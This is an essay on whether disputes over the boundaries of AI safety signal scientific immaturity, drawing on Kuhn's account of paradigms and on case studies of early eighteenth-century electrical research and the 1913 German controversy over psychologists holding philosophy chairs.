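# Whether disputes over who owns AI safety show that the science is immature

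## What Kuhn said about borders and maturity

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The people who work on it disagree about what the name covers. Some use it mainly for alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and for the catastrophes that very capable systems might cause. Others want it to include AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI ethics research is published largely at two conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and government institutes that test AI models also claim part of the work, and some claimants deny that others have the right to speak for the field.

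Many alignment researchers also call their own field preparadigmatic, a term they take from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described young sciences as collections of rival schools that argue over first principles until one piece of work wins over most of the next generation. This suggests that people cannot agree on who owns AI safety because the science is still immature. Whether that follows depends on what Kuhn thought about a field's borders and what happens to them when the field matures.

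### The claim that alignment is preparadigmatic

For Kuhn, a paradigm is a recognised achievement that gives a research community its model problems and solutions for a time, as Newton's *Opticks* did for eighteenth-century students of light. The achievement has to be striking enough to draw a lasting group away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Normal science is research that takes a paradigm for granted and solves the puzzles it raises. A field is preparadigmatic while its competing schools share no such achievement and keep arguing from first principles. It is mature once it has a paradigm that supports normal science. Maturity in this sense doesn't depend on a field's age, size, funding or usefulness.

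One argument for applying the label to alignment compares it with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A new paper in that field usually presents a familiar type of result, such as a lower bound on the resources a problem requires, a proof that a problem is complete for some class (as hard as anything in the class), or an algorithm. Someone with basic training can see where the result fits without knowing who wrote it. In alignment, the best guide to where new research fits is often the author's name and a few keywords, which connect it with a school that tends to go back to one researcher or laboratory.

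The comparison fits the history quite well. Kuhn says that before Newton, each writer on optics had to build the subject from its foundations, chose his supporting observations fairly freely, and wrote as much to argue with other schools as to explain nature. Kuhn insisted that these writers were scientists and contributed much of what Newton later used, but he denied that their combined work amounted to a science.

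Some people who accept the label don't want alignment researchers to settle on a single paradigm. If researchers organised the field around an abstract concept such as agency, they might need decades to turn it into anything that makes an AI system safer. If they instead decided now what kind of AI system to worry about and what counts as good behaviour, they would be relying on definitions that nobody yet has much reason to trust. One proposal therefore divides the work into specifying which AI systems are at issue, defining what it means for them to behave well, and solving the resulting problem, with several paradigms coexisting. Critics replied that the proposal was itself a mild attempt to give the field a paradigm, and that having one is a matter of degree.

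Other alignment researchers object to how their colleagues use the term "preparadigmatic", and one objection is that they misread Kuhn. Some of those colleagues have concluded that researchers in a preparadigmatic field should put a great deal of effort into explaining their assumptions, tools and strategy, so that a shared outlook can spread. The objectors answer that paradigms don't come about through explanation, and that a researcher would do better to find out which problems the rival camps consider important and then solve one. Kuhn's text supports the objectors. He wrote that paradigms gain their status by outdoing their competitors on a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute, and he remarked that early debates about method do more to define schools than to bring them together.

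A second complaint is that Kuhn's categories have little empirical support outside the case histories in his book, because "paradigm" and "normal science" lack definitions that would let someone test the theory on data from the decades since. This is a fair criticism of the book. Kuhn took his cases only from the physical sciences, partly because he did not feel competent to do more. He did suggest that a shift in the literature cited by research reports might indicate a revolution, and that citation links, conference attendance and the circulation of drafts might show who belongs to which community. But these measures would not show whether a community has a paradigm of the kind that supports normal science, which remains a historian's judgement.

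The objection most relevant to borders concerns aims. Kuhn wrote mostly about people trying to find something out, who can disagree even about what would count as progress or explanation. AI safety researchers are trying to make AI systems that do no serious harm. According to the objection, they therefore largely agree about ends and are confused about means, so a theory of how physicists come to share ends has little to tell them. The distinction between finding something out and making something is a good one, and Kuhn left room for it, as discussed below. The claim that safety researchers largely agree about ends is harder to accept, because an alignment researcher and an AI ethics researcher may well disagree about which harms come first. Some who doubt the label for alignment as a whole think it better suits interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, because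 researchers there are trying to describe an existing object. If they are right, the answer to "Is AI safety mature?" may differ from one part of the field to another.

### Where Kuhn writes about the limits of a field

Kuhn came to the idea of a paradigm after spending 1958–59 at a research centre among social scientists. He was struck by the number and extent of their open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions, yet physicists and chemists did not ordinarily argue about fundamentals, while such arguments seemed endemic among psychologists and sociologists. He explained the difference by paradigms, the shared examples of good science that let physicists work without agreeing on a general account of it.

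In Kuhn's story, psychologists and sociologists each disagree with their own colleagues about how to do their subject. He does not describe psychologists arguing with sociologists over who should study a topic such as crowds.

In Section II of the book, Kuhn writes that a new paradigm implies "a new and more rigid definition of the field", the phrase that most invites a reading in terms of borders. When a synthesis attracts most of the next generation, the older schools gradually disappear. Some of their members convert, while others keep the old views and the profession ignores their work from then on. People who cannot fit their work to the new paradigm must carry on alone or join another group, and historically many of them simply stayed in the philosophy departments from which the special sciences had come. Whole schools have survived outside professional science in this way, including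 astrology, which was once an integral part of astronomy, and a tradition of "romantic" chemistry around 1800. Life becomes easier for those who remain inside, because they no longer have to justify every concept. They also stop writing books for the educated public and start writing short articles that only colleagues can follow.

In Section V, Kuhn returns to standards and says that frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems and solutions regularly mark the preparadigm period. He found such debates in early optics and electricity, seventeenth-century chemistry and early nineteenth-century geology. He thought they almost vanish during normal science but return just before and during revolutions. *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* summarises his account of a mature science as a repeating cycle of normal science under a dominant paradigm, an accumulation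 of anomalies, crisis and then revolution. The change from Newtonian to quantum mechanics set off many debates about what physics should be, and some were still going on when Kuhn wrote, but physicists in the 1920s had not gone back to the preparadigm state of optics before Newton. A debate about standards can therefore occur either in a field that has not yet produced a paradigm or in one whose paradigm is under attack.

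Section IX adds that a revolution can change a science's borders, because adopting a new paradigm often means redefining the science. Its practitioners may hand some old problems to another science or declare them unscientific, and may make problems that used to look trivial central. Kuhn's clearest example is chemistry. Before Lavoisier, chemists tried to explain the qualities of substances, such as why one is acid and another metallic, by a small number of "principles", including phlogiston. Lavoisier's reform did away with the principles, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not fault a theory for leaving qualities unexplained. Twentieth-century chemists took up the task again with quantum mechanics, and had great success. Changes of paradigm thus moved the borders of chemistry at least twice after the field had its first paradigm.

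Late in the book, Kuhn discusses the recurrent debates about whether some social science is really a science. He thought the question of how to define "science" could not explain the passion in these debates, and that people were really asking why their field did not advance as physics did. Similar debates had taken place in the preparadigm periods of today's natural sciences. He expected the debates to end when the groups concerned agreed on their own achievements, with or without a definition. He noticed that economists argued less than other social scientists about whether they were scientists, and suspected this was because they agreed about economics.

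### The inference and its gap

One can build an argument about AI safety from these passages. If a field has a paradigm, its borders are settled. The borders of AI safety are not settled. Therefore, AI safety has no paradigm. The argument is valid, and few people will dispute that the borders of AI safety are unsettled, so its soundness depends on whether a paradigm always settles a field's borders.

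Kuhn's work gives that premise some support. He wrote that different scientific communities very rarely investigate the same problems, and that when they do, they share several major paradigms. In a 1969 postscript he added that each community ordinarily has its own subject matter, and that its members see themselves, and are seen by others, as uniquely responsible for a set of shared goals, including training their successors. He also held that scientists may not appeal to heads of state or the general public to decide a scientific matter, since only the professional group can judge professional achievement. Alignment researchers, ethicists and engineers work on the same systems, train separate sets of students and take their case to governments, so there is some reason to think that AI safety does not look like one of Kuhn's mature sciences.

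These statements describe only what is usual, though. "Very rarely" and "ordinarily" allow for mature communities that share a subject, so an unsettled border doesn't prove that a science is immature. At most, the statements support the weaker claim that an unsettled border makes immaturity more likely.

The larger problem is that Kuhn's phrase about a more rigid definition concerns competition between schools, while the dispute here is between disciplines that each have their own training, journals and successes. In Section II, Kuhn describes rival schools that study the same phenomena and compete to say what those phenomena are. One school wins, and the rest convert or find themselves outside the field. The new definition settles who belongs, and it takes effect because the winners stop reading the losers. No neighbouring discipline has to consent to it, and the passage doesn't address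 which discipline owns the subject.

Suppose alignment researchers came to accept a single achievement as the pattern for their work, and the few who refused drifted off into philosophy. The field would then be defined in the way Kuhn had in mind. But a university would still have to decide whether to teach alignment in the computer science department or somewhere else, and a legislature would still have to decide who must sign off before a company releases a model. AI ethics researchers could still say that the new science had solved the wrong problem.

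A subject can also have firm external borders without having a paradigm. The social scientists who surprised Kuhn at the research centre were recognisably psychologists and sociologists, but they still disagreed about fundamentals. Settled borders are therefore poor evidence that a field has matured, and disputes over borders may be poor evidence that it has not.

Kuhn's account of paradigms in large sciences makes it unsurprising that fields overlap. He observed that physical scientists all learn the laws of quantum mechanics, but some then study in detail how those laws apply to chemistry and others how they apply to solids, and each group takes its own models from what it has studied. Quantum mechanics is therefore a paradigm for many groups, but not the same paradigm for all of them, and it can support several traditions of normal science that partly overlap. Kuhn did not ask who decides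 what happens where they overlap.

### Exceptions that Kuhn made himself

Two of the exceptions in Section II matter for AI safety, and they are exceptions to different claims. The first is to Kuhn's claim that sciences typically begin with warring schools. His examples were the study of motion before Aristotle, of heat before Joseph Black, of chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and of historical geology before Hutton. He made exceptions for mathematics and astronomy, whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, and for fields that, like biochemistry, arose "by division and recombination of specialties already matured". Biochemists did not have to invent a first paradigm because they could inherit paradigms from the parent sciences.

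A field formed in this way might be new and have an unclear relation to its parent fields, but it could still support normal science from an early date. Kuhn did not say that biochemistry had trouble with its borders, but his account doesn't rule such trouble out, and a field assembled from pieces of older sciences is a natural place to look for it. Some would describe AI safety as such a field, combining machine learning, statistics, security engineering and parts of the social sciences. They would need evidence that the parts are themselves mature and that they have joined to form a field with its own puzzles, because borrowing methods from mature fields is not enough to make a field mature.

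The other exception concerns institutions. A group's first paradigm has usually gone together with specialised journals, specialists' societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum. Kuhn limited this to the sciences and expressly set aside fields like medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an external social need. People found medical societies and law schools because others fall ill and get into disputes, whatever the state of theory. Much AI safety research also responds to a need felt outside the field, and Kuhn would have granted this part of the objection about aims. Later in the book he contrasts scientists, who can concentrate on problems they have good reason to think they can solve, with engineers, many doctors and most theologians, who have to take up problems because they are urgent, whether or not the tools exist.

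In making this exception, Kuhn wrote only that the usual link between a paradigm and the outward apparatus of a discipline does not hold in need-driven fields. He did not write that these fields lack paradigms or that their border disputes never end. If journals, societies and curricula can arise there without a paradigm, then disputes over who controls them can presumably arise with or without one. That inference goes beyond Kuhn's text, though it seems a small step.

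He thought the link had held from about a century and a half before he wrote, when the institutions of scientific specialisation took shape, until shortly before 1962, when the "paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". In other words, people had by then begun to found journals and societies because having them looked scientific. The existence of dedicated conferences and degree programmes is therefore weak evidence either way about the maturity of a field that grew up in the twenty-first century.

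Kuhn admits in the preface that his contrast between the periods before and after a paradigm is "much too schematic". Each early school has something much like a paradigm to guide it, and in the later period two paradigms can, on rare occasions, coexist peacefully. Having a paradigm is not quite enough to show that a field has made the transition, which has seldom been as sudden or as clear as he makes it sound. Anyone who applies the scheme to a current field will find many cases that fit neither period.

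### What he changed afterwards

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn withdrew the idea that a field matures when it first acquires a paradigm. All scientific communities, including the early schools, share the kinds of things he had grouped under that word: generalisations, models, values, and solved problems that serve as examples. At maturity the nature of the paradigm changes. It now picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution, and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. Normal science can begin only after this change. The number of competing schools also falls sharply, usually to one.

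On Kuhn's revised view, every school has its own concepts, a literature and a few admired results, so finding these in a school of alignment research doesn't show that the field is mature. Anyone who claims that it is mature has to show that the whole community has puzzles its able members can count on solving, and that they agree when somebody has solved one.

The postscript also contains the passage that most weakens the argument from borders. Kuhn conceded that he had written as though names of subjects, such as "electricity" or "heat", were names of communities. Historian colleagues had pointed out that this is usually wrong. No physics community existed before the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two older communities, mathematics and natural philosophy, merged to form one. For long periods, no single community specialized in heat or the theory of matter. Kuhn concluded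 that a paradigm first of all governs a community of researchers, not the subject they study.

Kuhn used the theory of matter to answer critics who said he had exaggerated how much scientists agree. He accepted that scientists had long disagreed about matter, but replied that until about 1920 the subject did not belong to any one community. Many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, and they sometimes chose different ones and criticised one another's choices. He added that even members of a single community need to agree only on what their work requires. In the first half of the nineteenth century, for example, chemists shared the laws of constant and multiple proportion but argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

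If a paradigm belongs to a group, then several groups, each with a good paradigm, can study the same subject and disagree about it. Kuhn likewise said that communication between communities is sometimes arduous, often produces misunderstanding, and, if people persist, may reveal serious disagreements they had not suspected. The conditional premise of the argument from borders therefore looks wrong as a universal claim, because it confuses a contested subject with a community that lacks a paradigm.

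Kuhn ended the postscript by discussing readers who had applied his main theses to other fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he said that social scientists took an interest in the book before philosophers did. The enthusiasm puzzled him because he had borrowed the scheme of periods separated by breaks from historians of literature, music and politics, who had long used it. He wanted to explain how the developed sciences differ from other fields, above all in the relative scarcity of competing schools and in having only colleagues as audience and judges. He closed by calling for comparative studies of communities in other fields, including how they choose their members and what deviations they tolerate.

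In his last decades, Kuhn returned to problems that his 1962 book had left open, both in *The Road Since Structure*, his 1990 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, and in related essays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes a move from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science. One theme of the late work is how specialties multiply. A new specialty may split off from a parent discipline, as many have from philosophy and medicine. It may also form where two disciplines seem to overlap, becoming a third field with its own domain and methods while the original two carry on independently. According to some commentators, the 1962 book overlooked that forming specialties can end a crisis, because the scientists divide the territory and neither side has to win.

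In Kuhn's later view, mature sciences keep producing new borders, which people might then dispute. His late essays do not establish how often new borders are disputed when they form, but they make it hard to keep believing that a field settles its borders once, when it matures.

### Kinds of dispute, and when one counts as a sign

A border dispute is any lasting disagreement about where one field ends and another begins. It may be an ownership dispute, over who may do, teach, fund or certify a kind of work, or a standards dispute, over what counts as a legitimate problem, method or solution. Often it is both. The parties to an ownership dispute want jurisdiction, which is a recognised claim by a discipline or profession to do or judge a certain kind of work. Surgeons, for example, have jurisdiction over operations. At least some of the recognition has to come from outside the discipline or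 profession, from courts, employers, universities or patients.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the arguments people use to set real science, or their own field, apart from others. Boundary-work makes disputes over ownership hard to tell from disputes over standards, because a person who wants jurisdiction will often say that a rival's methods are unsound. It helps to ask what would end the dispute. A licensing law or a new department can end an ownership dispute without changing anyone's opinion about methods, but a standards dispute ends only if the parties come to accept the same solutions.

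Most of what Kuhn says about immature fields concerns disputes over standards among people who study the same phenomena. He expected these disputes to be common before a paradigm and rare during normal science. He says very little about ownership disputes between disciplines, and his few remarks in the postscript suggest that maturity does not prevent them. A Kuhnian argument that AI safety is immature is therefore stronger if it is based on researchers' disagreement about what would count as solving the problem, rather than on the number of professions that claim the field.

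With the deduction gone, one can still ask whether border disputes signal immaturity, as clouds signal rain without guaranteeing it. The strength of a sign depends on a comparison, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(dispute given immature) / P(dispute given mature)

The ratio is the probability that an immature field has a border dispute divided by the probability that a mature field has one. If the ratio is well above one, the dispute is evidence of immaturity, and the higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence. If the ratio is one, the dispute is no evidence at all, however bitter, because mature fields have such disputes just as often. If the ratio is below one, the dispute would count in favour of maturity.

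The argument from borders is the extreme case in this scheme. If a paradigm always settled borders, fields with paradigms would never have border disputes, so the denominator would be zero and a single dispute would prove that a field had no paradigm. But in Kuhn's account, fields with paradigms have disputes over standards during revolutions, and several established communities contested the theory of matter. The denominator is therefore above zero both for disputes over standards and for disputes across disciplines, though no reading of Kuhn can settle how far above.

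To tell whether disputes are a sign of immaturity, we have to look at mature fields as well as immature ones. A list of young sciences with disputes, however long, is evidence only about how often immature fields have them. If established sciences had disputes just as often, the list would tell us nothing about whether AI safety is immature. The difference between mature and immature fields may also depend on the kind of dispute, so it makes sense to record whether people in each case disagreed about ownership, standards or both.

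A test of whether border disputes show immaturity has to judge each field's maturity by something other than those disputes, or the reasoning is circular. Kuhn saw a similar circle in his own book, where a paradigm was what a scientific community shares and a scientific community was a group of people who share a paradigm. His remedy was to identify the community first, by its training, literature and patterns of communication, and then look for what its members had in common. His other marks of maturity can help avoid circularity here because they don't depend on borders. Researchers in a mature field take its foundations for granted, write short papers for colleagues, learn from textbooks instead of the original works, and recognise a solved puzzle when they see one. These marks are easier to apply in retrospect than to a field that is still changing, which is a reason to start with sciences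 whose early disputes ended long ago.

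## Two fields without a paradigm: early electrical research and German psychology

Electrical research between about 1700 and 1750 is Kuhn's best-known example of a science without a paradigm. *The Route to Normal Science*, the section of his book that covers it, describes much disagreement about what electricity was, but no quarrel over who had the right to study it. German psychologists between the 1870s and the 1920s faced both kinds of dispute. They held chairs of philosophy, and in 1913 more than a hundred philosophers asked universities and ministries to stop giving these chairs to psychologists.

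### Electricity before Franklin

The people who studied electricity called themselves "electricians". Kuhn counted almost as many views of the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters, among them Stephen Gray and William Watson in England, Charles Du Fay and Jean-Antoine Nollet in France, and Benjamin Franklin in Philadelphia. Most of them read one another's books, and they all drew on some version of the same philosophy, which explained nature by the mechanical action of small particles. But their theories had only a family resemblance, because different groups started from different electrical effects.

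One early group began with attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing. A rubbed glass rod pulls in bits of chaff, which then bounce off again. These electricians took the bouncing to be ordinary mechanical rebound rather than an electrical effect, so the early natural histories of electricity hardly ever mentioned it. The group also put off serious work on conduction, which Gray had recently discovered, for as long as possible.

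A few other electricians thought repulsion was as basic as attraction and changed their theories and experiments accordingly. They too could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Others started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, whereas earlier writers had pictured an "effluvium", or emanation, given off by non-conductors. The fluid theorists had difficulty explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. Each group could therefore explain what it considered central and treat its rivals' best evidence as secondary or as a problem for later. This was a standards dispute, since the electricians disagreed about which effects a theory of electricity had to explain.

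Several people who thought electricity was a fluid tried to collect it in a bottle. Their attempts led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge and gives a violent shock to anyone who touches the inside and outside at once. At least two investigators invented it independently. Kuhn thought someone exploring nature at random might never have found it.

Franklin tried to explain the jar almost from the start of his electrical work. He supposed that all bodies contain a single electrical fluid, and that a body is positively charged when it has more than its normal share and negatively charged when it has less. Charging the jar adds fluid on one side of the glass and drives an equal amount off the other, and the shock comes when the fluid flows back to restore the balance. Kuhn considered this explanation the most effective argument for Franklin's theory, although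 Franklin never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Franklin's successors could use his theory to tell which experiments were worth doing. They stopped defending their foundations in every book, chose a few effects to study in detail, and built special equipment to study them. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the one-fluid and two-fluid versions, and both sides carried on with the same research. Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, never accepted Franklin's theory. Franklin wrote that Nollet "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

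Historians' understanding of early electrical research has changed significantly since Kuhn made it a leading example, according to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), a review article in *Endeavour*. Kuhn himself apologised for attaching one man's name to a long episode. The comparison with psychology depends only on his claim that electricians argued over fundamentals around 1740 and did so much less a generation later.

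### Whether anyone fought over who owned electricity

Kuhn reports no ownership dispute, but this is weak evidence that there was none. He was interested in theories, and could easily have left a dispute over licences or fees out of a summary of a few pages. He took some of his detail from a then unpublished paper by his student John Heilbron, who later wrote a standard history of early electrical research.

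More generally, fights over who owned the field were unlikely because no university had a chair of electricity to award and no authority licensed people to do electrical experiments. Gray was a dyer, Watson an apothecary and Franklin a printer. An electrician who thought his rivals incompetent could say so in print, but he held no post that let him exclude them.

Medicine is the most likely exception. From the 1740s both physicians and travelling demonstrators gave patients electrical treatment, and physicians had a profession to protect. If physicians tried to stop the demonstrators, that was an ownership dispute, but over who could treat the sick rather than who could investigate electricity. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar would not have settled it.

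Early electrical research therefore provisionally counts as an immature field in which nobody seriously contested ownership. If so, the lack of a paradigm is not enough to cause an ownership dispute. There must also be something, such as a salaried post, that one group can have only if another goes without.

### How psychologists came to hold philosophy chairs

Much was at stake in disputes over psychology in nineteenth-century Germany. According to *O Manifesto dos filósofos alemães contra a psicologia experimental* (de Freitas Araujo, 2013), a Prussian decree of 1824 made psychology compulsory in the state examination for secondary-school teachers. Universities therefore had to teach it, but the state created no chairs in psychology and left the teaching to philosophy professors. Psychology thus became a university subject more than half a century before any philosophy faculty had a psychological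 laboratory.

Wilhelm Wundt founded his psychology laboratory at Leipzig in 1879. He had studied medicine and worked as an assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz before becoming a professor of philosophy. In *Psychologism*, a sociological study of these disputes, Kusch (1995) describes how Wundt ran the laboratory. At the start of each semester, Wundt announced the topics, divided the members into research groups and appointed an experienced member to lead each one. The institute owned the records of the experiments, published or not. Wundt supervised 186 dissertations at Leipzig. When he founded a journal for the laboratory's results in 1883, he called it *Philosophische Studien* (Philosophical Studies). He later admitted that the title was a battle cry, meant to show that the new psychology claimed a place within philosophy.

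In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, the sociologists Ben-David and Collins (1966) offered an explanation of why men like Wundt made this move. As Kusch reports their argument, physiology had higher standing, but philosophy offered a better chance of a professorship. Physiologists could gain both advantages by bringing experimental methods into philosophy, which created a hybrid role of physiologist and philosopher. Later historians objected that competition in philosophy was also severe, and that some men took up experimental psychology because a technical specialty gave them an edge over other philosophers. Kusch accepts the correction but keeps the idea of a hybrid role, because both supporters and opponents of the new psychology described its practitioners that way.

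By one contemporary's count, experimental psychologists held 3 of Germany's 39 full professorships of philosophy in 1892, 6 of 42 in 1900 and 10 of 44 in 1913, a rise from under 8 per cent to nearly 23. Seven of the ten in 1913 were students of Wundt or students of his students. De Freitas Araujo points out that the lack of separate chairs constrained both sides. An experimental psychologist who wanted a permanent post had to take one from philosophy, while a philosopher who could not run a laboratory had little hope of a chair that came with a psychological institute.

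### Experiment, logic and the study of thinking

The parties also disagreed about what experiments could show. "Psychologism" was a term of abuse for the view that logic, or the theory of knowledge, rests on facts about how people think. Wundt distinguished psychologists, who describe how people think, from logicians, who describe how people must think to reach scientific knowledge. But he also held that nobody could develop a scientific logic without first studying thinking psychologically, which gave psychologists a part in a central subject of philosophy.

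Edmund Husserl attacked psychologism in his *Logische Untersuchungen* (Logical Investigations) of 1900. He held that psychological laws generalise about real events in people's minds, whereas logical laws are ideal and hold whatever anybody thinks. By 1913 he was claiming that psychologists must base their methods on the results of phenomenology, his study of the essential structures of experience. August Messer, a philosopher who worked on the experimental psychology of thought, replied that the distinction was purely theoretical and made no difference to research. The accusation of psychologism had spread so widely by 1907 that Rudolf Eisler complained one could no longer tell who was guilty of it.

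The experimenters also disagreed with one another. Wundt trusted experiments on sensation and perception, but came to believe that experiments didn't work well for studying thinking, willing and emotion. He wanted psychologists to study language, myth and custom as well, under the name *Völkerpsychologie*. He also insisted that mental events have their own causality, which physiologists could never explain. Oswald Külpe, his former assistant, rejected all of this. He wanted to explain mental processes by physiology and thought that experimenters could, in principle, study any topic in psychology.

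At Würzburg, Külpe and his colleagues set one another problems and reported what went through their minds while they solved them. They concluded that much thinking takes place without images or sensations. Wundt called the work "sham experiments". He complained that the observer could not determine when the mental process would occur or follow it without disturbing it, and that nobody could repeat the observation or vary its conditions. Karl Bühler, whose papers Wundt had singled out, answered that Wundt was judging from his writing desk. They all called themselves experimental psychologists, but they could not agree on what an experiment was. Their dispute is a clear example of the debates over legitimate methods that Kuhn thought typical of a preparadigm period.

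### Marburg and the declaration of 1913

The open conflict began at Marburg, where Hermann Cohen and Paul Natorp led one of the main schools of neo-Kantian philosophy. In 1908 their faculty created a junior professorship and tried to give it to an experimental psychologist. Over the next three years the ministry of education repeatedly refused, because it had meant the post for philosophy. Cohen retired in June 1912. He and Natorp wanted the philosopher Ernst Cassirer to succeed him, but their colleagues put two experimental psychologists at the top of the list, and the psychologist Erich Jaensch received the chair that autumn. Natorp protested in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a national newspaper, that a chair of philosophy had again gone to a special science that had no more to do with philosophy than any other. He added that the Marburg school had effectively been destroyed.

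Husserl had suggested to Natorp in 1911 that philosophers form a kind of professors' union against experimental psychology. After Marburg, the two drew up a declaration with Heinrich Rickert, Wilhelm Windelband, Alois Riehl and Rudolf Eucken. The six sent it to the German-language universities and the ministries of education, and published it in the journal *Logos* in March 1913.

The signatories were polite about experimental psychology, calling its advance "highly gratifying" and saying that it now required "the full energy of a scholar". They argued that one person could no longer represent both psychology and philosophy, and that philosophy was losing chairs just when more students wanted to study it and needed guidance on general questions of worldview. They demanded that governments support experimental psychology only by creating separate professorships for it, and that governments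 create a new chair for a philosopher wherever a psychologist already held a chair of philosophy.

The organisers were less polite in private. In a letter edited by Bohr and Hartung (2020), the writer, apparently Rickert, recalls telling people at Marburg that any appointment of an experimental psychologist to a philosophy chair seriously harmed philosophy and the university. He adds that he has not yet drafted the declaration because the wording needs great care. The letter suggests that the organisers would have objected to such appointments even if one scholar could have managed both jobs, though it doesn't prove that their concern for psychology was insincere.

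The organisers counted 106 signatures, and de Freitas Araujo lists that many names. Karl Marbe, a psychologist who had studied with Wundt, found in 1913 that the organisers had miscounted and that there were 107, the figure Kusch uses. The sides did not divide strictly by discipline. Messer signed, although he was one of the ten experimentalists with a philosophy chair, and so did G. F. Lipps, one of the psychologists whom the Marburg faculty had wanted to appoint in 1908. A psychologist could have good reasons to want separate chairs, since he might then get a post without having to pass as a philosopher.

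### The replies

Wundt, who was eighty, answered with a short book, *Die Psychologie im Kampf ums Dasein* (Psychology Struggling for Survival). He opposed the separation, arguing against the philosophers and also against the psychologists who wanted it. By his count, nearly half of all psychological literature extended into metaphysics or the theory of knowledge. He feared that psychologists would become mere artisans if they were cut off from philosophy. He proposed that the larger universities have three chairs of philosophy, one for psychology, and that no one who was only an experimentalist should qualify to teach.

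He spent more of the book on Külpe than on the signatories. Külpe thought no single person could combine psychology with philosophy, and he wanted experimental psychologists to seek chairs in the medical faculties. Hermann Ebbinghaus, known for his experiments on memory, had argued in 1907 that psychology would never develop fully while it remained subordinate to philosophy. Carl Stumpf, who directed the institute in Berlin, disagreed and considered psychology the foundation that united the philosophical disciplines. The psychologists therefore did not agree on where the border of their field should be.

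Marbe replied with statistics. He calculated that only about 41 per cent of full professors of philosophy had signed, and that they knew less about the subject than those who had not. Over the previous ten years, 7 per cent of the signatories had published on modern psychology, compared with 51 per cent of the others, and 25 per cent had taught courses on it, compared with 43 per cent. The philosopher Paul Hensel objected by asking whether anyone would expect judges who petitioned against appointing Assyriologists to the bench to sign in cuneiform. Marbe's figures show that the signatories had less experience of psychology, but this could settle the matter only for someone who already agreed that such experience was the relevant qualification.

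The philosopher and sociologist Georg Simmel made the most direct attack on the new psychology's results. He wrote that he had followed experimental psychology for twenty-five years and, apart from Fechner's law and occasional intellectual stimulation, could not name anything in it of significance for philosophy. (Fechner's law relates the strength of a sensation to the strength of the stimulus.) The year before, Marbe had published a survey of some 200 psychological studies that he thought useful to other fields, including philosophy.

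### The case for a Kuhnian reading

This dispute probably supports the argument from borders better than any other ownership dispute. The two sides disagreed about chairs of philosophy and about whether experiments could help answer questions about mind and logic, and these disagreements were closely connected. Wundt believed that logicians need the results of psychology, which would make a psychologist a reasonable choice for a chair of philosophy. Husserl believed that they do not, in which case appointing a psychologist would make no more sense than appointing a chemist. The universities could have met the declaration's demands by funding new chairs, but that would not have settled whether Wundt or Husserl was right. Neither side had an achievement like Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar.

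Even so, the lack of a paradigm does not fully explain the dispute. Full professorships of philosophy rose only from 39 to 44 in about twenty years, while psychologists gained seven of these chairs. Philosophers would have had reason to protest even if they had thought the psychologists' work was sound. The comparison with electricity supports this, because the electricians also lacked a paradigm but had no chairs to lose.

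Kusch thinks the causes ran largely in the other direction, with philosophers' opposition to experimental psychologists causing the debate over psychologism. He points out that accusations of psychologism peaked at the same time as the quarrel over the declaration, and that both died down once psychologists no longer threatened to take more chairs. If he is right, the fight over ownership helped produce the disagreement about logic, so that disagreement is not independent evidence that the field was immature.

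The timing fits his account but probably does not support it as strongly as he claims. Gottlob Frege argued against psychological logic in 1884, when experimental psychologists held very few chairs, and philosophers largely ignored him. The competition for chairs therefore better explains why so many people took up the arguments after 1900 than why anyone thought of them. The quarrel over the Würzburg experiments is clearer evidence of immaturity, because Wundt and Külpe both already had chairs and disagreed as psychologists about how to study thinking.

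The 1913 border dispute between philosophy and psychology also does not clearly show that psychology in particular was immature, because philosophers had no paradigm either. Marbe remarked that the philosophical literature contained endless contributions that had been rejected as often as accepted, and Simmel himself saw philosophical systems becoming more diverse.

### Separate chairs and continuing disagreement

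The First World War ended the public debate, and the border became clearer in the following decades, though neither side had won. Under the Weimar Republic, no experimental psychologist won a vacant chair of philosophy, and philosophers took back the chairs in Bonn and Breslau. Psychologists turned to applied work instead. Marbe, who had studied judgement at Würzburg, now studied advertising and accidents and devised aptitude tests for train conductors, dentists and prison guards. By 1931 there were six full professorships of psychology, most at technical universities and commercial academies.

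In 1930 the psychologists sent the ministries their own petition, asking for separate full professorships of philosophy, education and psychology at every German university. They conceded that one person could not teach and study both philosophy and psychology, much as the philosophers had said in 1913. De Freitas Araujo dates the institutional separation of the two subjects to the middle of the century, and reports that philosophers and psychologists at German universities now have almost no contact.

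The psychologists kept disagreeing with one another as this border settled. During the 1920s they wrote constantly of a crisis in their subject, but disagreed about what it was. Some blamed a split between experimenters and those who tried to interpret mental life as historians and poets do. Eduard Spranger feared that this split would produce two separate psychologies. Bühler observed in 1926 that even the daily newspapers reported the crisis, and that no two writers meant the same thing by it.

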